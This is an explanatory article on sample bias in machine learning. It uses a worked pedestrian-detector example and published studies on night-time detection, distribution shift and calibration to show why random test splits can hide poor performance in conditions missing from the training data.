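# Sample bias in machine learning: how unrepresentative training data make models fail, and how to check for it

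## What sample bias is and why an ordinary test misses it

Sample bias in machine learning is a systematic difference between the cases a model learns from and the cases it is later used on, caused by how its developers obtained the training data. For example, if a company trains a pedestrian detector on footage shot mostly in daylight but its customers also drive at night, the sample is biased and the detector may do badly in the dark. The company's own test may not reveal this weakness, because the test footage usually comes from the same collection.

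Developers build most such models by supervised training. They collect cases, each with an input x (an image, a patient's record) and a label y (where the pedestrians are, what the diagnosis was). A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs on those cases match the labels as closely as possible. A model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise the training cases, so a low error on them proves little. Developers therefore set some labelled cases aside before training and measure the error on this held-out test set. Many also hold out a validation set for choosing among candidate models, because a test set used to choose a model no longer gives a fair estimate of that model's error. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) warns that whether data count as a test set depends on how people use them, not on what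 they are called.

Even when a test set is used carefully, its error estimates the error in deployment only if the test cases and the deployment cases follow the same probability distribution, meaning that every kind of case is equally common in both and has the same labels. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, calls this one of the most common assumptions in the design of learning algorithms, but says it often fails because nobody has complete control over how data are gathered. One of the paper's examples is a model that predicts the side effects of a treatment. The model learns from patients who received the treatment, and doctors do not choose those patients at random.

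### Definition, and what sample bias is not

Call the cases from which the model learns the training sample, and all the cases it will meet in use, each as often as it occurs there, the deployment population. Zadrozny describes selection with a variable s, which equals 1 for a case that enters the sample and 0 for a case that does not. Developers have only the cases with s = 1. The sample is biased when

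P(x, y | s = 1) ≠ P(x, y),

where the right-hand side gives the probabilities of inputs and labels in the deployment population. Heckman (1990), in *Selection Bias and Self-selection*, puts the cause in words: the problem arises when some rule other than simple random sampling picks cases from the population of interest. Nobody need have intended the rule. Camera cars that go out during office hours follow one.

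Sample bias differs from random sampling error. If 30% of driving happens at night, 10,000 frames picked at random from all driving will include about 3,000 night frames, with a standard deviation of about 46. A collection with only 500 night frames is more than fifty standard deviations below that, so chance does not explain the shortfall. Random error also shrinks as the sample grows, but bias does not. The mean squared error, the usual measure of total error, is the bias squared plus the variance. *Missing data as data* uses it to compare large self-selected samples with small designed surveys, which have less bias but more sampling error.

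Sample bias is also separate from labeling errors, such as an annotator overlooking a pedestrian in a dark frame. A collection with no dark frames can have perfect labels, so checking the labels won't reveal that dark frames are missing.

The word "bias" has another meaning in the phrase "bias-variance trade-off", where it means the error that remains when one averages a model's predictions over many possible training samples, typically because the model is too simple for its task. A straight line fitted to a curve has this kind of bias even when the sample is perfectly random. This bias interacts with sample bias. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation, and they expect every practical model to be misspecified to some degree. Such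 a model can't fit every case well and fits best where the training cases are dense, so sample bias determines which cases it fits poorly.

### A detector that is weak at night

Take an invented pedestrian detector. Its developers trained it on 10,000 frames, 9,500 from the day and 500 from the night, and their customers do 30% of their driving at night. It misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. Suppose for simplicity that pedestrians are equally common in day and night frames. The overall miss rate is then the miss rate in each condition multiplied by that condition's share of the frames, summed over the conditions:

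- on a test set drawn like the training sample, 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%
- in deployment, 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% = 7.4%

The developers expect the detector to miss 29 of every 1,000 pedestrians, but it will miss 74, 60 of them at night. The gap of 4.5 percentage points is the difference between night's share in real use and in the data (0.30 − 0.05), multiplied by the difference between the night and day miss rates (20% − 2%). If either difference is zero, there is no gap. A shortage of night frames would therefore not distort the score of a detector that worked equally well in the dark. A mismatch in frequencies is a reason to check for a problem, but it doesn't prove there is one.

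Deleting the 500 night frames would leave only daytime streets in the test set, so the measured miss rate would improve to 2% even though the collection had become worse. The true miss rate would probably rise above 7.4%, because the 20% miss rate at night came from a detector trained on some night frames.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between training and deployment in the probabilities of inputs and labels. It covers more than sample bias, because even a perfectly random sample of last decade's traffic can differ from today's if the traffic has changed. Three named forms of distribution shift differ in which part of the joint probability P(x, y) changes.

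Under **covariate shift** the inputs differ in frequency but the relation of label to input does not:

P_train(x) ≠ P_deploy(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_deploy(y | x).

"Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input. The shortage of night frames is a covariate shift, provided that the correct label for a given image doesn't depend on how common such images are. Amos Storkey gives a medical example in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer from recent smoking habits, and then a public smoking ban changes how much people smoke. The mix of inputs changes, but the risk that goes with a given habit stays the same.

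Under **label shift**, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, the labels differ in frequency but the inputs that go with each label do not:

P_train(y) ≠ P_deploy(y), while P_train(x | y) = P_deploy(x | y).

Diagnosis is the standard example because diseases cause symptoms, as the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes. Suppose a sign on an X-ray appears in 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of those without it. In a hospital sample where half the patients are ill, a patient who shows the sign has a 90% probability of having the disease. In a screening programme where 5% are ill, that probability is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. The disease looks the same on X-rays in both places, but a model that learned the 90% probability in the hospital would raise far too many alarms in the screening programme.

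Under **concept shift** the relation of label to input itself differs:

P_train(y | x) ≠ P_deploy(y | x).

As the X-ray example shows, label shift also changes P(y | x), but only because the frequency of the labels changes. People usually reserve the term "concept shift" for a change in what the label means or in the mechanism behind it. For example, if a carmaker decides that people on electric scooters now count as pedestrians, the correct label for an old image of a scooter rider changes even though the image is the same.

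Economists studied the selection problem well before it had these names. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated it as an error in how a regression is specified and applied the remedy to women's labour supply, where wages exist only for women who have jobs. In Zadrozny's summary, the key insight was that the model can be corrected by estimating each observation's chance of entering the sample, though Heckman's procedure worked only for linear regression. The term "covariate shift" goes back to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Shimodaira showed that, with a large sample, a misspecified model predicts better if each case is weighted by the ratio of its input's frequency in the population to its frequency in the sample, whereas a correctly specified model does best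 with equal weights. Zadrozny (2004) then stated the problem for classifiers, which assign cases to categories, and examined whether biased selection would still affect each common learning method given unlimited data.

Researchers have never fully agreed on the terms. Zadrozny uses "sample selection bias" mainly for selection that depends only on the input. Storkey calls that "covariate shift" and uses "sample selection bias" for selection that depends on the label.

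### Rare conditions and absent ones

Zadrozny's favourable results all assume that P(s = 1 | x) is greater than zero for every x, which means every kind of case that occurs in deployment must have had some chance of entering the sample. This property is called coverage, or common support in statistics.

With 500 night frames, the detector's developers can estimate its miss rate at night. If they hold out 2,000 frames at random, about 100 will show night streets. With one pedestrian in each, a true miss rate of 20% would appear as 20%, give or take 8 points. That estimate is rough, but if they score the night frames separately, it is precise enough to distinguish from 2%. They could also count each night frame eight times and each day frame once, which would raise the night share from 5% to about 30%. With no night frames, they can do neither, and they would need an assumption or new data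 to judge how the detector performs at night.

### Why a random split cannot reveal the bias

The usual way to make a test set is to shuffle the collection and split it. Shuffling leaves about 5% night frames in both parts, so the test set resembles the training set. Two companies could have identical collections and detectors, but one sells to a delivery fleet that does 5% of its driving at night and the other to drivers who do 30%. A random split gives both companies a figure of 2.9%. That figure is right for the first company and too low by a factor of two and a half for the second, and neither can work out from the collection alone whether its figure is right. A random split does detect memorisation, which is its purpose.

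Cross-validation, which repeats the split so that each case serves once as a test case, has the same limit. Sugiyama and colleagues note that its error estimate is almost unbiased if training and test inputs share a distribution, but can be biased under covariate shift. In a simulation, they fitted straight lines to a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2, and used cross-validation to choose a setting of the fitting method. Settings chosen by ordinary cross-validation gave an average test error of 0.356. Weighting the cross-validation to correct for the shift reduced the error to 0.077, close to the 0.069 they got by using the test cases themselves to choose the setting.

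A test set can share the training data's bias even when it comes from a different year. In rain forecasting, researchers often over-represent rainy situations on purpose, because heavy rain is rare and matters most. Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026), in *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, trained a model on rain-heavy German data from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on two sets from 2020, each with 122,644 sequences. They drew one set uniformly, to match continuous operation, and the other by the same rain-favouring rule as the training data. They then divided the number of places and times with forecast rain by the number with observed rain, so a score of 1 is ideal. For light rain, the model scored 1.54 on the uniform set and 0.69 on the rain-heavy one. It forecast light rain about 50% too often in the uniform set, but a developer who trusted the rain-heavy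 test would have adjusted it to forecast more. A second model, trained on uniformly drawn data, showed the same reversal (1.38 and 0.59), so the fault lay in the test set. This bias is related to label shift because selection depended on the outcome, whereas the night frames involve a difference in inputs.

*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) examines a benchmark for recognising pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. Properties of the image files alone were almost enough to predict the label within the training pool, but they failed to predict it on the benchmark's separate official test set. A model that had learned only these properties would therefore have done well on a test set split from the training pool. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), which reviews the wider literature on evaluation, finds that random splits can give optimistic estimates and represent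 deployment poorly. It lists splits by date among the safeguards, but the rain forecasts show that testing on a later year helps little if the same selection rule applies to it.

### Why more data from the same source does not help

Suppose the developers test the model on 2,000 pedestrians and it misses 2.9% of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2% to 3.6%. With 200,000 pedestrians from the same source, it narrows to roughly 2.8% to 3.0%. The miss rate in deployment, 7.4%, lies outside both intervals, so the larger test makes the developers more confident in an estimate that is wrong for deployment.

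Survey researchers call this the big data paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two 2021 surveys of COVID-19 vaccination among adults in India with national vaccination records. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and overstated uptake by 37% on average. The smaller, designed survey had 2,700 and overstated it by 14%.

When more data from the same source are used for training rather than testing, they can reduce the errors caused by sample bias, depending on the learning method. A hundred times as many frames from the same cars would include 50,000 night frames instead of 500, and the detector would probably improve at night even though their share of the data stayed the same. Zadrozny ran a similar test on census records, making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample as older people. As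 the sample grew, logistic regression closed the gap to a model trained on unbiased data, but naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent of one another given the label, made more errors.

*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) tests models trained on eight large tables of real data, with 10,000 to about ten million rows. The test cases differed from the training rows ("shifted" cases), and most came from later periods. More data usually helped. But when the researchers tuned neural networks on validation rows from the training distribution, extra rows beyond a certain point in several tasks kept improving the ordinary score while performance on the shifted cases got worse. When the validation rows resembled the shifted cases, performance on those cases generally held steady or improved with more data.

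They also ran a weather experiment in which every training row came from late spring and the test rows came from July. They write that more rows from late spring "do not restore the missing seasonal coverage". One model's July forecasts began to get worse as they added spring rows, even though it also had June examples to learn from. For a neural network, they used the June examples only to choose its settings, and it held up better.

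## How models behave in conditions missing from their training data

Training makes the sum of a model's errors on its sample as small as possible, and cases outside the sample don't enter that sum. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, writes this rule for a detector of cars, people and other road objects as

θ₀ = arg min_θ Σ_k L(x_k, y_k, θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the loss (the measure of error on one image), and the sum runs over the images in the training set.

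For the pedestrian detector, the training loss adds up 9,500 terms from daytime frames and 500 from night frames. If the developers delete the night frames, two settings of the parameters that give identical outputs on every daytime frame have identical losses, even if one finds every pedestrian in the dark and the other finds none. Which setting training produces depends on the network's design, its random starting values and the order in which it processes the images. The detector's behaviour at night is then a by-product of what it learned from the daytime frames. It may still work well, since a person's outline is visible in fairly dim light, but the training procedure did not optimise for that.

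A condition that is rare in the training data counts toward the total training loss, but with little weight. Suppose the training sample has 500 night frames and 9,500 day frames, and a small change to the parameters would lower the average loss on night frames by 0.10 and raise it on day frames by 0.01. Over the sample, the total loss would fall by 500 × 0.10 = 50 on night frames and rise by 9,500 × 0.01 = 95 on day frames, so training would not make this change. But over 10,000 frames from deployment, 3,000 of them dark, the loss would fall by 300 on the dark frames and rise by 70 on the rest, so the change would have helped the customers.

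This conflict arises when a model can't fit both conditions well at once. A large neural network usually can, and the night frames may then account for more than 5% of the total loss. If training has reduced the average loss to 0.1 on the 9,500 day frames but it is still 1.0 on the 500 night frames, the day frames contribute 950 to the total and the night frames 500, which is over a third. A flexible model can therefore learn a good deal from a few hundred unusual frames. But it can also memorise them. Their loss then falls close to zero and they have almost no further effect on the parameters, even if the model can't find pedestrians in new night frames.

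### Cues that hold only in the sampled conditions

Many features of a daytime image indicate a pedestrian, such as the outline of the body, the colour of clothes, a shadow at the feet, or dark legs against pale asphalt. If nearly every training frame contains all of them, a detector that depends on the shadow can reach as low a loss as one that depends on the outline. After sunset, the sun no longer casts a shadow, and headlights may light only the legs. The detector that depends on the outline can still use the part that is visible, but the developers could not have distinguished it from the other detector using the daytime data.

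Muhovič and Perš (2025), in *MULTIAQUA*, measured this kind of dependence using a boat that carried a colour camera, a thermal camera and a LIDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Darkness ruins the colour images but hardly affects the other two sensors. They trained an existing network, CMNeXt, on daytime recordings only, to label every pixel as sky, water, fixed obstacle or moving obstacle. To score it, they divided the area where prediction and truth agree by the area that either covers, for each class, and averaged the results.

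Muhovič and Perš trained a network on daytime recordings that combined colour images with thermal and LIDAR data. It scored 88.8% by day and 50.5% at night. When they removed the thermal and LIDAR inputs from the night test, the score was 50.7%, so the network had been getting nothing useful from them. They then retrained the network on the same recordings, with the main change that they ran every training example through it twice, once complete and once with the colour image blanked out. The score rose to 72.2% at night and 93.0% by day. The thermal and LIDAR data had contained the necessary information, but in ordinary training the colour images were enough to reduce the loss, so the network never learned to use the other inputs.

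Two other networks gained 24 and 32 points at night from the same change, though one of them lost almost four points by day. The exact night scores are less certain than the comparison between training methods, because all 200 labelled night frames come from a single recording on a river in Slovenia, and Muhovič and Perš evaluated whichever version of each model did best on the set being tested, which tends to inflate scores. Both training methods had that advantage, so it can't explain a difference of more than 20 points.

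### Night driving with and without night images

Xu varied the share of night images in five training sets drawn from BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images. Each set had 40,000 images, with night images replacing day images in steps from one set to the next. Xu trained the same small detector (YOLOv5s) on each set for 20 passes through the data, then tested all five trained detectors on night images only.

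The score was mean average precision, written mAP@0.5. A detector assigns a confidence to each box it draws, and users keep the boxes above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of real objects found, but usually lowers precision, the share of kept boxes that are correct. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over all classes, of which there were ten here. The "0.5" means that a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover.

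| Day images in training | Night images in training | mAP@0.5 at night |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0 | 31.8% |
| 35,000 | 5,000 | 41.9% |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 43.4% |
| 25,000 | 15,000 | 44.1% |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 45.5% |

Adding the first 5,000 night images, which made up one in eight of the training images, raised the score by 10.1 points. The next 15,000 raised it by another 3.6. This fits the loss argument, in which the largest change comes when the loss first includes night images.

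Because the total stayed at 40,000, the improvement can't be the effect of a larger training set. The fixed total also means that every added night image displaced a day image, and Xu reports scores at night only, so the experiment doesn't reveal what the day scores lost, if anything. Xu used one detector and one random seed. A different seed can move a score somewhat, and steps of 0.7 or 1.4 points may be no more than that. A jump of ten points is much harder to put down to luck. The table is also blank where the invented detector sits. Its 5% share of night frames would correspond to 2,000 images out of 40,000, somewhere on the steep part of the curve between 31.8% and 41.9%. (Xu also ran a statistical test for the difference between day and night images and tried adding synthetic night images, which helped most where real ones were absent.)

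A second experiment produced a far larger effect. For *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, Mishra and Lone (2025) photographed traffic signs at night in six districts of India, using a cheap action camera and several smartphones. Their dataset, INTSD, has 6,004 night images that contain signs. Using the eight kinds of sign that INTSD shares with an existing Indian daytime dataset, they trained detectors on three sets of images: daytime images alone, daytime images plus an equal number of night images, and night images alone. They tested every detector on night images from INTSD, in five rounds that each held out a different fifth of the data.

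| Training images | YOLO-TS, mAP@0.5 at night | LENS-Net, mAP@0.5 at night |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 5.31% | 5.87% |
| Day plus equal number of night | 91.82% | 94.32% |
| Night only | 92.06% | 93.82% |

YOLO-TS is an existing traffic sign detector, and LENS-Net is Mishra and Lone's own. The scores varied by only about a point between rounds, so chance does not explain a gap of more than 86 points.

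Mishra and Lone also tested recognition separately from detection, by cutting the signs out of the night images along their true outlines and having the model classify each one as one of eight kinds. The day-only version of YOLO-TS was right 71.81% of the time, compared with 93.92% for the version trained with night images added. The day-only version could still identify most signs in the dark when their locations were given, but its ability to find a small sign in a large dark image collapsed.

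The missing night images probably explain less of this collapse than the table suggests, because the daytime training images came from a different dataset. When Mishra and Lone moved from day-only to mixed training, they added night images, but they also added the cameras, roads and labelling habits of INTSD, all of which the test images share. A detector trained on one team's daytime photographs might also do poorly on another team's daytime photographs. INTSD contains 1,012 daytime images from the same routes, and running the day-trained detectors on those would show how much of the failure is unrelated to light.

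The high scores may also be inflated. The images come mostly from video, so the same physical sign can appear in several of them. Mishra and Lone describe dividing the images so that each fifth has the same mix of sign types, which doesn't keep every picture of one sign in the same fifth. The night-trained detectors may therefore have been trained on other pictures of some of the test signs. The mixed training set was also about twice the size of the daytime one, but doubling the data would not by itself raise a score from 5% to 92%, and the night-only results show that the extra data isn't needed to explain the increase.

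Xu's experiment gives the better estimate of how much accuracy a detector loses when its training data lack night images, because its day and night images came from the same collection. The loss was about 14 points of mAP@0.5 for a small detector. The INTSD result is better read as the combined effect of several missing conditions. Companies usually face several missing conditions at once when they train on a public dataset and then install their own cameras in their own region.

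### Missing night images and the difficulty of darkness

A pedestrian detector can do worse at night than by day even if its training sample is unbiased, because dark images contain less information. Sensor noise hides faint edges, long exposures blur moving people, and headlights cause glare. Some pedestrians are invisible in the image, so no training set would help a detector find them.

In 2018, Neumann, Karg and Zhang published NightOwls, a dataset of 279,000 night frames from 40 recordings in three countries. They compared five pedestrian detectors of the time and found a clear gap between day and night accuracy, even for detectors trained on night data. Those detectors are long out of date, but the reason for the gap is partly physical and still applies.

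Morawski, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *NOD (Night Object Detection) Dataset*, divided low-light photographs into extreme and milder darkness. A detector that had not been trained on their images had an average precision of 72.8% in the milder group and 21.7% in the extreme one, a gap of 51 points. Further training on low-light images raised these figures to 88.5% and 64.3%, which cut the gap by about half, to 24 points.

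Comparing two models on the same night images, one trained with enough night images and one without, isolates the effect of sample bias. Comparing one model's day and night scores mixes that effect with the difficulty of night images. For example, a hypothetical detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. If its developers retrained it with plenty of night images and it then missed 8% at night, 12 of the 18 percentage points between day and night would be due to the shortage of night images and 6 to darkness. Collecting more night images can eliminate the 12 points. To address the other 6, the company would need a better camera, stronger headlights or a thermal sensor, or it would have to limit where the car drives at night.

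Even when models are trained on night images, their test scores can overstate how well they work in the dark. Mishra and Lone discarded frames with so much glare or blur that no signs were visible. This is sensible for a training set, but it also removes from the test the frames on which every detector would fail. Muhovič and Perš found most of their night colour images too dark to label precisely, so they had their annotators work from the thermal images instead. With only the colour images, the annotators would have had to leave out or guess at many of the obstacles that make the night test hard.

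Models don't always do worse in conditions missing from their training data. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from another dataset, ACDC. One of the stronger detectors, YOLO11m, had an mAP@0.5 of 68.2% on clear days, 68.8% in fog, 51.7% in rain, 51.6% in snow and 31.7% at night. The other four showed the same pattern, losing at most 3% of their clear-weather score in fog and between 50% and 63% of it at night.

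The fog images are a useful but imperfect control. They also came from ACDC, so the change of dataset alone probably explains little of the fall at night, but they show different streets and contain only 23 buses. The night average gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people, so a quarter of it depends on just 22 trucks, on which YOLO11m scored 5.7%. For cars, of which the night set has 2,000, the score fell much less, from 83.1% to 65.2%. Mahin and colleagues trained no detector on night images, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the fall came from the missing training data and how much from the darkness itself.

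On this evidence, a developer who could afford only one more round of data collection would do better to collect at night than in fog, even if both conditions were equally absent from the training data.

### Why a model can be confident and wrong

A model that failed in the dark but signalled that it was unsure would be much less dangerous, because the car could slow down or hand over to its driver. The usual way of computing confidence doesn't guarantee such a signal. The last layer of a typical classifier produces one score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

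p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

If an image patch scores 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "no pedestrian", the model's confidence in "pedestrian" is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Multiplying both scores by five, to 10 and 5, raises the confidence to 99% but doesn't change the model's answer. Doing the same on every patch would therefore leave its accuracy unchanged. Many detectors apply the two-class form of this function separately to each kind of object, so their confidence can also change without any change in accuracy.

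Softmax computes confidences only from the differences between the class scores, and no term in it measures how much the input resembles the training data. The confidences must also add up to 1, so the model divides 100% among the known classes even when the input is unlike anything in the training set.

Training tends to make the scores large. The common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. Raising that confidence from 73% to 99% on a case the model already gets right cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.01. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can therefore keep lowering the loss by enlarging its scores, without getting any more cases right. Large scores are appropriate for the training cases because the model is almost always right about them, but the same parameters also produce the scores for a night image, which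 the model may get wrong.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a more general result about ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. A network built from these units is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions and, within each region, computes its scores as f(x) = Vx + a, with a fixed matrix V and vector a.

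Multiplying an input x by a growing number t moves it away from the origin. Because there are finitely many regions, the point eventually enters one and stays there. The scores are then tVx + a, so the scores and the differences between them grow in proportion to t, as in the example where both scores were multiplied by five. Softmax then drives the confidence in the leading class towards 100%. The exception is a direction in which the scores of two classes tie for the lead and grow at the same rate, which is why Hein and colleagues say that such networks "almost always" give high confidence far from the training data.

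The theorem concerns inputs that move away from the training data without limit, so it doesn't prove that night images must get high confidence. Pixel values have a maximum, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence can't become arbitrarily high when inputs are bounded. Darkening an image also makes its pixel values smaller, whereas the proof relies on inputs going to infinity. The result does refute the expectation that confidence falls by itself as inputs become less familiar. Hein and colleagues then trained networks with an added requirement of low confidence far from the data. This reduced the unwanted confidence and left the error on the original task about the same, so high confidence on unfamiliar inputs is a product of ordinary training and can be changed.

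At night, the more common failure for object detectors is to miss an object. The detector gives a real pedestrian a score below the threshold, so the rest of the car's software receives the same output as it would for an empty road. In Mahin and colleagues' results for people, all five detectors had recall 19 to 24 points lower at night than on clear days, while precision changed by less than 4 points in either direction. YOLO11m found 55% of the people on clear days and 36% at night, but about three quarters of the boxes it labelled "person" were right in both conditions, so an engineer who checked only the boxes would not notice the decline.

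Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, write that a miss "leaves no trace at run time". They tested YOLOv8x, a detector trained on a general collection of photographs, and set its threshold so that it missed 20% of objects in clear daytime images from BDD100K. At the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold for night images brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Many of the missed objects were therefore among the detector's low-scoring boxes, along with many false ones. A car can't brake for that many false alarms, so adjusting the threshold doesn't make up for scores that fail to separate real objects from background in the dark.

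### Calibration under shift

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. The standard measure is the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

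ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. A value of 0 is perfect.

Calibration depends on the mix of conditions, just as the miss rate does. Suppose a detector assigns 90% confidence to a set of boxes, and 92% of them are right by day but only 60% at night. If 5% of these boxes in the test set come from night frames, 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 60% = 90.4% are right overall, and the developers conclude that the detector is well calibrated. In deployment, where 30% come from night frames, only 82.4% are right. The detector was already overconfident on night frames during testing, but there were too few of them to lower the average much.

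In 2019 there were many methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, but nobody had compared them rigorously and at scale on shifted data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark for doing so with classifiers, and listed sample bias among the causes of such shifts. Work from those years generally found that models became less accurate, less well calibrated and more overconfident as the shift became more severe.

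Later measurements are more mixed. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers (ResNet, ViT and Swin) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, and on 97 variants of it. Ninety-five of the variants were made by applying 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, at five strengths each. The other two consist of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 was newly collected using the original procedure, and ImageNet-A contains images chosen because an older network misclassified them.

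As the earlier literature had led people to expect, the older models' calibration error rose with the strength of the corruption, and on ImageNet-V2 it was 0.016 to 0.051 higher than on the original images. The newer models were underconfident on the original images, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt, for example, classified 86.2% of these images correctly but had a calibration error of 0.094, against 0.038 for the less accurate ViT. The newer models' calibration improved under shift, and on ImageNet-V2 their calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037.

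Hekler and colleagues attribute this to two errors that offset each other. In every model they tested, a shift raised confidence relative to accuracy. This made overconfident models more overconfident, but it brought the confidence of underconfident models closer to their accuracy, even though they were making more mistakes. The improvement therefore depends on a model starting out underconfident by the right amount, and developers often remove that underconfidence before release.

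Developers recalibrate models with methods such as temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant before softmax. They choose the constant using held-out data that resemble the training sample. For an underconfident model, the constant is less than 1, so the scores grow. Dividing by 0.2, for example, turns scores of 2 and 1 into 10 and 5. On the original images, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. But on the two strongest levels of corruption, it left EVA's calibration error 0.018 and 0.034 higher than it was without scaling. Recalibrating on a biased sample can therefore make confidence less reliable in the conditions that the sample lacks.

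The direction of a detector's calibration error is hard to predict. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used outside their training domain, reports that they may become overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can differ between classes, object sizes and parts of the image. Mahin and colleagues found as much variation between detector designs. The calibration error of DETR rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night, and that of Faster R-CNN rose from 0.20 to 0.26. The three YOLO detectors stayed at or below about 0.02 in every condition, and each had a slightly lower error at night than on clear days.

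Mahin and colleagues take the YOLO calibration figures as a sign of more reliable confidence, but this is true only for the boxes the detectors drew. Calibration error is calculated from detections, so it leaves out the pedestrians a detector missed. At night, YOLO11m had a calibration error of 0.014 but missed 64% of the people. Judging a detector by its calibration therefore also requires knowing its recall in the same condition.

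Hekler and colleagues also tested whether the good behaviour of newer classifiers carries over to specialised data. They took networks already trained on ImageNet, trained them further on 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions, and applied 15 kinds of corruption, some of them typical of clinical images, such as black corners. Calibration error now rose with classification error in all the networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from earlier training on huge numbers of similar photographs, not from the design of the networks. ConvNeXt still had the lowest calibration error under these corruptions, so the choice of network made some difference. But medical developers commonly start from a pretrained network and have only a few thousand images of their own, so it is safer for them to assume the older pattern, in which confidence becomes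 less trustworthy as images depart from the sample. This is one reason some developers add a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs.

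## Describing the population the model will meet

The developers of the pedestrian detector could work out its 7.4% miss rate only because they knew that their customers do 30% of their driving at night. Most teams start without such a number and have only a collection of data and a general idea of the customer. A team first has to write down where and when the product will run, because it can't tell what the data lack from the data alone. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown.

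### Units, conditions and shares

The description starts by defining the unit, meaning what counts as one case. For the detector this could be a frame, a trip or a pedestrian, and the choice changes the numbers. The 7.4% figure assumes that pedestrians are equally common in day and night frames. If a night frame instead contains half as many pedestrians as a day frame on average, night accounts for 30% of frames but only 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%, of pedestrians, and the detector misses 5.2% of all pedestrians. Hospitals similarly choose between counting patients and counting visits. In a clinic where 900 patients come once a year and 100 come ten times, the frequent visitors are 10% of the patients but make 53% of the visits. The best unit is the one in which the team counts harm, such as pedestrians missed or patients wrongly sent home.

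Next, the team lists the conditions that could change the model's error, drawing on the physics of the sensor, accident reports and complaints, and published tests. The detector's list includes light, because cameras depend on it. It also includes fog, which ranks lower because it had little effect on the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested.

The team then estimates how common each condition is. This takes less work than collecting test data, because nobody has to mark the pedestrians. A timestamp and a location are enough to tell day from night. If the developers pick 1,000 trips at random, take one random moment from each and find that 300 of those moments fall at night, they can estimate the night share of trips to within about 3 percentage points. (For the share of driving time, they would have to give longer trips a proportionally higher chance of selection.) Before a product's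 release, the team has no trip logs and has to rely on traffic surveys, weather records or data from an earlier product's customers. It should then give a range. If night makes up between 20% and 40% of driving, the detector's expected miss rate lies between 5.6% and 9.2%.

For the detector, the description might begin like this:

| Condition | Values | Share of driving time | Basis | Still unknown |
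|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Day / night | 70% / 30% | Trip logs | How much night driving is on unlit roads |
| Weather | Dry / rain / snow / fog | 78% / 20% / 1% / 1% | Weather records matched to trips | Spray from other vehicles |
| Road | City / rural / motorway | 50% / 30% / 20% | GPS traces | Roadworks |
| Camera | Current model / replacement | 100% / 0% at launch | Production plan | Date of the switch, dirt on the lens |
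| Pedestrians | Adults / children / wheelchair users | No estimate | None | How often cars meet each group |

The unknowns belong in the table because a later reader will otherwise assume that someone checked them. Without the last row, an engineer who found no wheelchair users in the data would have no reason to think anything was missing.

### How quickly conditions multiply

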